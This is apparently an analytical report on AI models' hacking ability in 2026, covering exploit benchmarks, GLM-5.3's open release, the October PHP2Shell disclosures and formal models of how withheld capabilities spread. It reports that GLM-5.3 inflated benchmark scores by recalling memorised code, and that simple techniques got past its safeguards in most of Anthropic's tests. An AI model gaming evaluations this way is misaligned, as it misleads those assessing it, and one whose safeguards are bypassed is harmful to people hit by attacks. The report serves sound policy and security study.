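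Two new benchmarks soon gave better evidence of what the model could do. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its models on both. ExploitBench, the test of Chrome flaws that AISI and CAISI later gave Kimi K3, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It gives a model the patch for each flaw and scores the exploit on 16 increasingly powerful abilities. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of six attempts. With the same tools, no other model reached it for any flaw.

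The second benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 repaired flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them within the two-hour limit, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, but the developers of ExploitBench checked the records from that benchmark.

It is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a data-transfer program that several AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

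### Other models and the published examples

In April two security companies argued that models already on sale could do much of what Anthropic had shown. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, took code from Anthropic's published examples and asked a range of models what was wrong with it. The Decoder reports that all eight models he tried on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system spotted it and suggested a plausible way to exploit it. The eight included the smaller gpt-oss model, which costs 11 cents per million tokens.

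The models' results varied much more on a flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The larger gpt-oss model reconstructed the whole published attack in a single run, but Qwen3 32B, which had detected the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

The other company, Vidoc Security, tested two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, with a freely available coding tool. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both found a flaw in the encryption library Botan every time. In a third program, they picked out the right part of the code but incorrectly described the rule that it broke. Vidoc paid less than $30 for each file it scanned.

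Fort's models had a far easier task than Mythos Preview because he had already chosen the code for them. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one is faulty. A model that always flags the faulty one but also flags 5% of the sound ones would get a perfect score if Fort showed it only the faulty function. On the whole program, it would produce about 500 false alarms and one real finding, which would make it nearly useless to somebody who had to check every warning by hand.

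In a follow-up, Fort showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and only the larger gpt-oss model reliably identified it as safe. In every run, the smaller gpt-oss model, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave false reasons why it was still dangerous. Their success on the faulty version is therefore weak evidence that they could tell safe code from flawed code.

Fort replied that this supports his main point, that the system for checking and sorting a model's findings matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has results from searches in which nobody told it where to look. It says it has reported 15 flaws in OpenSSL and five in curl. The two studies are fair evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated its lead in finding flaws. They hardly tested Anthropic's claim about exploits, since describing an attack is much easier than getting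 one to work.

### Closed rivals catch up

OpenAI was the first to come close to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also found that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview had never been special.

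Epoch AI traced that impression partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing's members received. Several of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, the later version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overtook Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, SC Media reported. Anthropic had led closed rivals on this test for about three months. OpenAI also reserved its strongest hacking features for vetted users, so the capability had spread to a second company but not to the public.

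Open-weight models still seemed some way behind. In June a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits in real attacks weren't very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In July Drew Dennison of Semgrep, a security company with access to Mythos, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. Kimi K3 completed none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks that month, which suggested he was right.

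### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners would get access first, while Z.AI tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release on safety grounds before.

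Z.AI presented the model as a way to help defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's claim that its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells a competing closed model, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make attacks considerably worse.

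Z.AI published the weights about two weeks after its announcement, as planned. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, that took about three months. Z.AI's founder, Jie Tang, made a closer prediction in June, saying his company would probably have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year.

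### How close GLM-5.3 came

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | Z.AI | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: share of the 16 abilities achieved | Z.AI | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0%; GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic's private test: full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
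| Index based on four benchmarks | CAISI | About four months behind | Best US models |
| CyScenarioBench: multistage attacks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | Best result for an open-weight model |

Z.AI's narrow win on CyberGym means little. A model only has to make a program fail, which is much easier than taking control of it, and Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated.

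GLM-5.3 is far behind in one ExploitBench result and almost level in the other, but the two results use different rival models and different scoring. Z.AI compared its model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and which is modestly better than Mythos Preview. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI pooled the abilities the model achieved over three runs, which gives credit for partial progress. Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

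Mythos Preview also looks less capable when measured by attempts than by its earlier score of 21 flaws out of 41. The 56 successes in September were 14% of attempts. If the chance of success were the same for every flaw, a model with that rate would exploit about 59% of the flaws, or 24 of the 41, at least once in six tries. The two results are roughly consistent, and both show that an attacker who can try repeatedly will exploit many more flaws than the success rate of a single attempt suggests.

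Six extra successes in 410 attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview was better. The same goes for the difference between 4% and 6% on Anthropic's private test, where GLM-5.3 attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks. The comparison with GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 is more telling, because both failed on all the tasks that GLM-5.3 solved. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 only two months before it announced GLM-5.3.

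Anthropic also had security experts work with the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of direction from an expert. It found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a researcher's time. The people running these demonstrations knew what to ask for, so the results don't show how a beginner would fare.

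GLM-5.3's safeguards would have given the public little protection. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests but failed against Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic has competing interests here. Announcing that a free rival model nearly matches one it sells is awkward for the company, but the finding also supports its view that governments should test powerful open models, and it makes Claude's safeguards look good.

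CAISI has no commercial stake in the comparison, but it belongs to a government that is in dispute with China over these models. In an assessment published on 17 September, it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI estimated the four-month gap by combining its results using the same statistical method it had used for GLM-5.2.

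That estimate is consistent with the announcement dates, since GLM-5.3 was announced 18 weeks after Mythos Preview. However, CAISI's comparison included some American models that only vetted users could access, so the gap may have been smaller for everyone else.

Irregular's test suggests a larger gap between closed and open models in long attacks. Irregular, whose benchmark several American developers also use, first saw a closed model make similar progress in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

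Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of how well models find flaws. It had planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original code can notice what somebody has changed, but its memory would not help it find a real flaw that has been in the original for years. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so this probably inflates every model's scores on such tests.

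### How Z.AI's model gained the ability

noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.AI, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. Z.AI trained the model on a larger and more varied set of tasks, including finding flaws in software, and rewarded it for succeeding. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled.

Z.AI called the hacking ability "emergent". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company meant to improve flaw-finding and did not intend such a large gain in writing exploits. But according to the same article, the model could earn rewards for exploiting flaws during training, so Z.AI should not have been very surprised by the gain.

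In their September advisory, the American security agencies gave a different explanation, that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. The two accounts are compatible, because training on another model's answers is a form of further training and Z.AI has not disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3. It did say that AI agents built many of the practice tasks and that a separate agent graded the results. If any of those agents ran on an American model, that model could have contributed a good deal without GLM-5.3 imitating its exploits.

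The scores make it unlikely that GLM-5.3 learned to write exploits mainly by copying GPT-5.5's answers. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, well below the 54.4% that Z.AI reports for GLM-5.3. Z.AI ran its own test, so the comparison is imperfect, but the two testers' scores for GLM-5.2 were only three points apart (21.4% and 24.4%). A model that learns from another model's answers can still surpass it by then training on its own attempts. OpenAI's safeguards should also have kept most exploit-writing out of the answers that Z.AI could collect.

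The White House's April memorandum on distillation claimed that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true and cited the hacking ability of the earlier GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If he is right, a high score does not rule out distillation by Z.AI either.

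The weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are both public, so outsiders could use a test of common ancestry to check whether one descends from the other. The test would not show whose answers Z.AI used during development. There is no public evidence that Z.AI had stolen weights.

Practice on software tasks is the best-supported explanation for the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. It is unknown how much American models helped to prepare that practice or to train GLM-5.2. Z.AI also knew from Anthropic's announcement that a model could learn to write such exploits, and from late May it had public benchmarks to measure its progress.

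### The October disclosures

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people in the industry began to speak of "Black October". In early November, the security company Hacktron followed up on each of them in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

| What was affected | Repaired or contained | Harm known by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites | 21 October | Attackers took over 24 firewalls; many other attempts |
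| Brotli, Google's software for compressing web data | 21 October | US government lists it as exploited; few details |
| Plex Media Server | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, a service for software developers | 21 October | None reported |
| Security certificates from the company eMudhra | 17 October | No misuse confirmed |

The PHP flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. Researchers had known of the underlying weakness for years but thought it too difficult to exploit. In early August the security company Calif built working exploits using its own expertise and AI tools from an OpenAI programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later found the flaws too. Wiz's discovery is more clearly independent than OpenAI's, because Calif was already working with OpenAI.

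Several groups found the same neglected weakness within about eleven weeks of each other. Nobody would have expected this from the 2017 studies. Although it is only one case, it fits the suspicion that people who search with similar models will find the same flaws.

MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz and others prepared fixes in private for about two months. But Amazon recorded an attempt to use the exploit on 17 October, four days before the patch, and has not been able to say how the attacker got the details. After the announcement, Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and eventually millions.

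Very few of these attempts are known to have worked. An attacker has to adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to each target, because small differences in server setup can make it fail. Wiz had seen no complete success in its own data by early November. The main exception was a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which discovered the campaign, found signs that the attackers used AI tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

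GLM-5.3 seems to have had little to do with these events. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the PHP flaws with closed models. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the exploit to new targets within hours, while the open models it tested never succeeded. Closed models with safeguards were evidently useful to some attackers too. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America, with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company.

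The repairs were disruptive and incomplete. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed updates. According to GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026), PHP's maintainers released new versions for the four branches they still supported, but for 8.1 and older they made no official release and only corrected the source code of some branches. Volunteers did much of the work, according to Sundararajan in *Black October*. A related flaw, which affects only unusual set-ups, still had no fix in early November, though nobody had reported an attack that used it.

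More such weeks seem likely. According to Mother Jones, the large companies and open-source projects that Epoch AI tracks used to report a couple of dozen critical flaws a month and now typically report 600. Brockman said that the slow, manual process behind the PHP repair would not cope with the number of flaws he expects. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) rightly warns that the rise in reported flaws does not mean an equal rise in successful attacks. Many of those flaws had existed for years, and people can now repair the ones that defenders report.

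### Whether an open Mythos would have been manageable

A few weeks before the October disclosures, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but by accelerating what was already happening. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had reached the level that people feared. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

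Lambert was responding to strong warnings. In April, Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" once such capabilities spread. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be a disaster if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what he called a forced update to how the industry works with software, which would be expensive and hard work. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He thought the damage so far had fallen on those who run large digital products. Public infrastructure had not gone down, but he acknowledged that this could change.

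Fasano and colleagues had meanwhile concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit from the model too. Both they and Lambert could be right, because Lambert's claim is about what attackers have done rather than what they are able to do.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are also a poor guide to what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the end of August, Glasswing's members had been searching for flaws for more than four months, and companies had had the same time to prepare for faster attacks. An open release in April would have given attackers the model on the day defenders first heard of it. How much the extra time mattered depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws software owners had repaired by August, which can't be worked out from Anthropic's total.

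Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool. The team behind the Firefox experiment had GLM-5.3 writing exploits within weeks of its release, but the team was well funded and experienced. A month or two without a disaster is therefore good evidence that such a model won't bring down the internet as soon as it is released or leaked, but much weaker evidence about the following year.

Criminals might also use GLM-5.3 without anyone knowing, because an exploit doesn't show which model wrote it. In the firewall campaign, investigators had the attackers' tools and still could not tell whether AI had written the exploit. A steady rise in successful break-ins, especially at organisations that install updates slowly, would support Anthropic's view even if nobody could trace any of them to GLM-5.3. If losses stay near their earlier level through 2027 while open models keep improving, Lambert's original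 view will have been right.

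## What closing one route achieves

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but Z.AI still published GLM-5.3 less than five months later, apparently without stealing any weights. Supporters of open release use cases like this to argue that withholding a dangerous model is pointless because others will get the capability anyway. Whether they are right depends on which other routes stay open, how fast they are, and who can use them.

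### Adding up the routes

Commey's model treats each route as a draw that an actor keeps repeating, with the same small chance of success each day. If a route has a constant rate of λ a year, the chance that it has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt). If several routes are statistically independent, the chance that all of them have failed so far is the product of the separate chances:

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

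This formula describes a single route whose rate is the sum of the other routes' rates, so the mean wait is one divided by that sum.

Suppose a state-backed hacking group wants a capability that one company has withheld. In this invented example, the group's yearly rate of acquiring it is 0.5 through independent development, 0.4 through a rival company's open release, 0.3 through distillation and 0.1 through theft.

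| Routes stopped | Total rate | Mean wait | Chance of success within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 9.2 months | 73% |
| Theft | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |
| Distillation | 1.0 | 12 months | 63% |
| Theft and distillation | 0.9 | 13.3 months | 59% |

Perfect security against theft delays this group by about three weeks, because theft had only a 1 in 13 chance of being the route that succeeded first. Stopping distillation delays the group by nearly three months. Stopping both delays it by 4.1 months, slightly more than the sum of the two separate delays. Closing a route adds more delay when the other routes are already closed. If the company had already stopped distillation and the rival had decided not to publish, stopping theft would add four months instead of three weeks.

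These rates apply to one group and may be quite different for another. For example, a small criminal gang may be unable to develop, distil or steal a model, so its only route is a rival developer's open release. Its mean wait is then 30 months, and better security at the company does not directly change that.

### When the routes are connected

Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose chips are equally likely to turn out plentiful or scarce. Plentiful chips raise the rates for independent development, the rival's release and distillation by half, and scarce chips cut them by half. Theft needs few chips, so its rate stays at 0.1. The average rates are the same as before, but the hacking group's mean wait is 6.3 months if chips are plentiful and 17.1 if they are scarce, or 11.7 on average. Adding the average rates gave 9.2 months, which was about a fifth too short.

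Stopping theft also gains 1.6 months instead of 0.8, because theft still works when a chip shortage has slowed the other routes. A developer that assumed the routes were independent would undervalue its own security.

A government that could keep chips scarce would delay the group almost as much as one that stopped both theft and distillation. This is the main attraction of export controls on chips. But Commey points out that such controls can only slow the training of future models, and cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The access effect that *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes also works against the controls, because it makes it cheaper for every developer to reach a given capability and so raises several rates at once.

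One route can also depend on another. If half of the rival's chance of publishing a comparable model depends on distilling the company's model, stopping distillation also cuts the rival's rate from 0.4 to 0.2. The hacking group's mean wait then rises to 15 months instead of 12. The criminal gang's wait doubles from 30 months to 60, even though the gang could never have distilled anything itself. The dispute over what Moonshot and Z.AI took from American models therefore matters even to people who worry only about petty criminals.

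On the other hand, a group that loses one route may put the money into another. If the hackers spend their distillation budget on their own research and raise its rate from 0.5 to 0.7, stopping distillation delays them by less than a month instead of nearly three.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a closer connection. Gan, an economist, studies how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, the country that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts, the time the follower needs to catch up is

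(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap, a is the distance the follower covers each month by its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

For example, suppose a follower starts 30 units behind the leader, and each month its own research closes 1 unit of the gap and diffusion closes 13.3% of it, which is 4 units in the first month. At that initial speed of 5 units a month, the follower would catch up in six months, but it needs about 12 because diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. These figures roughly match Gan's main scenario. Halving diffusion lengthens the wait to 16.5 months. Halving the follower's own research has exactly the same effect, even though it supplied only a fifth of the progress at the start, because near the end the follower has little left to learn from the leader and must rely on its own research. With no diffusion at all, catching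 up would take 30 months, and with no research of its own, the follower would never fully catch up.

Under the sum-of-rates rule, closing a route that supplies a fifth of the total achieves much less than closing one that supplies four-fifths. Gan's model gives a different answer because the follower needs both routes. Which of the two fits depends on the capability. A hacker who steals a finished AI model needs nothing else from the developer, whereas a laboratory that reads a rival's papers still has to do its own work.

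In a fuller version of the model, computing power doubles every six months and the delay shrinks during the pause. A follower that breaks the pause on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that breaks it after two years needs 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability has not changed. Gan took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up from another group's scenario rather than measuring them, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

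### "Others will have it anyway"

The argument for release is that others will soon obtain the capability anyway, so withholding the model achieves little and releasing it does little harm.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the weights of the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Before OpenAI published those weights 264 days later, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that holding back part of the work was therefore futile.

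The students showed that people outside OpenAI could replicate the model, but they had expertise in machine learning that most fraudsters lack. Once they published their copy, a fraudster could get the model without that expertise. The students had predicted that others would get the model, and this came true partly because the students made it available.

The claim that others will obtain a capability anyway is sometimes false. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, discussed an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Companies defended a reported sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates by saying that China would otherwise make the same offer. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that China could not make the chips, and Toner agreed. Anyone who makes this argument about a model should be able to name the other supplier and say what it can deliver.

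Even if others will succeed by another route, how soon they do so should be judged against the time defenders need. Helen Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer" (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the spread altogether. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise expect control over the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also working to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

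Withholding a capability can still be useful, although both proposals accept that others will have it eventually. A nine-month delay is worth a good deal if people use it to prepare, for example by replacing old computers in hospitals, but almost nothing if nobody acts. Nine months may also be too short, since Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most of the safety practices they discuss take more than two years to prepare. They add that slowing the spread gives developers time to agree on such practices before more developers reach the frontier and agreement becomes harder. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, an early leak would also be worse than a late one, because the leaked copy could keep getting more capable.

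The argument that "others will publish, so we may as well" is also flawed because the others may be reasoning the same way. Suppose ten developers have the same dangerous model and each has a publication rate of 0.1 a year. The mean wait for the first release is 12 months. If one developer never publishes, the wait rises to 13.3 months, so each of the ten would be right that its own restraint gains only about six weeks. But if five hold back, the wait is two years, and if all ten do, this route stays closed.

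Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and ignore the likelihood that another group will publish the same thing. They still let researchers consider the chance that attackers will discover the knowledge themselves, since attackers will not join in any restraint.

This rule works well for a field whose norms are still forming, but less well for a developer whose rivals have already published. It would also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to what is already public, so it is hard to reconcile with assessing marginal risk. A sensible compromise is to count whatever people can already download, because nobody can withdraw it, and to be much more sceptical of predictions about what other developers will do. Those developers may not have decided yet, and a release by one makes the next easier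 to defend.

### Who is delayed

Withholding a model delays some groups far more than others. Commey calculates what a release adds for each group. A group that acquires a substitute at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λt) of still lacking one after t years, and a release today adds the capability only in that case. The gain is therefore q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the capability is to that group. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates, a period of one year, and the same q for every group.

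| Group | Yearly rate | Has a substitute anyway after a year | Gains from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders in general | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

On these figures, withholding the model hurts defenders more than it hurts an intelligence service, which is a reason to release it. But withholding it also keeps it from nearly every opportunistic attacker. People who say "the bad guys will have it anyway" are usually thinking of the intelligence service.

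The comparison between defenders and sophisticated attackers can easily reverse. If defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and attackers slowly (0.2), a release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. A capability that is much more useful for attack than for defence can also favour attackers, even when they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders. Nobody has measured these rates. Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models, but it doesn't show how long a particular gang or hospital takes to get a working substitute. For instance, Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors to run Kimi K3, so many people who can download it cannot use it.

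Commey's formula gives the largest gain to the people with the fewest alternatives, but those people may also be the least able to use what they get. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of being able to use a release and no other way to get the capability. The release then makes the difference in 5% of cases. For an intelligence service that could certainly use the release but has a 90% chance of getting the capability anyway, it makes the difference in 10% of cases. For a criminal gang with a 70% chance of being able to use it and a 20% chance of getting the capability elsewhere, it makes the difference in 56%.

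Who falls in the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who were close to reaching it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could have written it from the paper. Trained weights help people who could not afford the training. Ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with almost no skill. A model that writes and tests exploits on its own may do the same, so the protection that the beginner's 5% suggests could disappear as models improve.

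Defenders gain from publication too. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, how much they gain depends on whether they already knew of the danger, how many people would work on a solution once they heard of it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. These factors favor defenders when the danger is a software flaw. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers would also probably have found many of the flaws without publication.

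In other fields, publishing a weakness or a design helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped countries make bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build a better shelter.

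Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would do more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and companies cannot easily tell their staff to stop recognising people by voice.

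The exploit-writing models of 2026 attack software, the field where publication most often helps defenders. However, publishing a model differs from publishing a flaw, because a model can keep finding flaws after each patch and can work out new attacks from the patches themselves. The good record of disclosing software flaws is therefore only weak support for publishing such models.

### Whether defenders finish in time

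One way to help defenders without helping attackers straight away is to give defenders the model first, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Commey sets a condition for this to work. Defenders must have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute, and also before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish in time is

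μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction on the left is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

At Commey's illustrative deployment rate of 2.5 per year, defenders take an average of 4.8 months to deploy. The table combines that average with the earlier example of the hacking group.

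| | Six-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|
| All four of the group's routes open | 56% | 64% |
| Theft and distillation stopped | 60% | 71% |
| All routes open, defenders twice as fast | 76% | 79% |

Doubling the speed of defenders achieves far more here than doubling the window or closing two of the attackers' routes, and would do so even if attackers were faster. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would hardly change that. With all routes open, a two-week window like the one Z.AI gave its partners would succeed only about 9% of the time, though a few well-prepared partners might do much better than an average defender.

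In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) examine the race between defenders and attackers in more detail. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the patch. They assume that each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI model. For example, they estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance a week of finding a given flaw, and then a 26% chance a week of turning it into an exploit.

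By those figures, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average for a single flaw, while a defender with the same model needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so the defender is faster on average, though either side may still finish first. Landolt and colleagues modelled what happens when both sides get better and better AI models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and found that attacks became more frequent while defenders fared about the same. Defenders did considerably better when they got the new model first, because they then had a better model than the attackers.

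The best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair, and only 12 weeks with one. The researchers ask readers not to treat the 24-week figure as precise. They could not measure the weekly chances, so they had GPT-5.1 estimate them from published tests while playing five kinds of security expert. Having some window was still best in at least 80% of their trials with different estimates.

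A bigger limitation is that attackers in this model get the new capability only when the developer releases it, and cannot steal it, distil it or download a rival's equivalent. A 168-day window that opened on 7 April 2026 would have closed on 22 September, more than three weeks after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. Some defenders finished in time. Mozilla, for example, used its early access to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox. But the developer could not have guaranteed that attackers would lack the capability for the full 168 days, and a plan that relied on this would have left slower defenders exposed.

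### Four ways to release a model

Commey combines these considerations to compare four policies. Under controlled access, the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. A defender-first window gives selected defenders early access before public release. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, one with safeguards and one with almost none. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, counting later years for less.

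| Policy | Score with the starting values (higher is better) | Best in the main set of cases | Best when inputs vary more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights, few safeguards | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

The main set consists of 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Commey chose the input ranges to illustrate the arguments rather than estimating them from data, so the percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges made controlled access look almost as good as safeguarded release, and narrowing them reduced its share to 8%. The best defender-first window with the starting values was 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit Commey set, so that length is not a recommendation either.

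The study is more useful for showing which assumptions favour which policy. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in only 2.5% of the cases with the least misuse but 38% of those with the most. Its share fell from 25% to 13% as attackers found substitutes faster, and from 32% to 7% as the assumed benefits of open access grew. Someone could therefore agree with supporters of release about attackers and still reach the opposite conclusion because they value privacy, competition and research less.

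Safeguarded release does best when many independent defenders each protect something that a central team would miss. Its share rose from 27% to 60% as this effect grew stronger. That result depends on defenders using the model. When Commey allowed for a delay between release and use, immediate safeguarded release beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers did.

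Safeguarded release also depends on safeguards that anyone with enough skill can remove. Under the starting values, these safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, simple techniques usually got past the safeguards, so 62% may be too high for some models. If instructions for these techniques spread among casual users, safeguarded release would become more like release with few safeguards, which scored worst.

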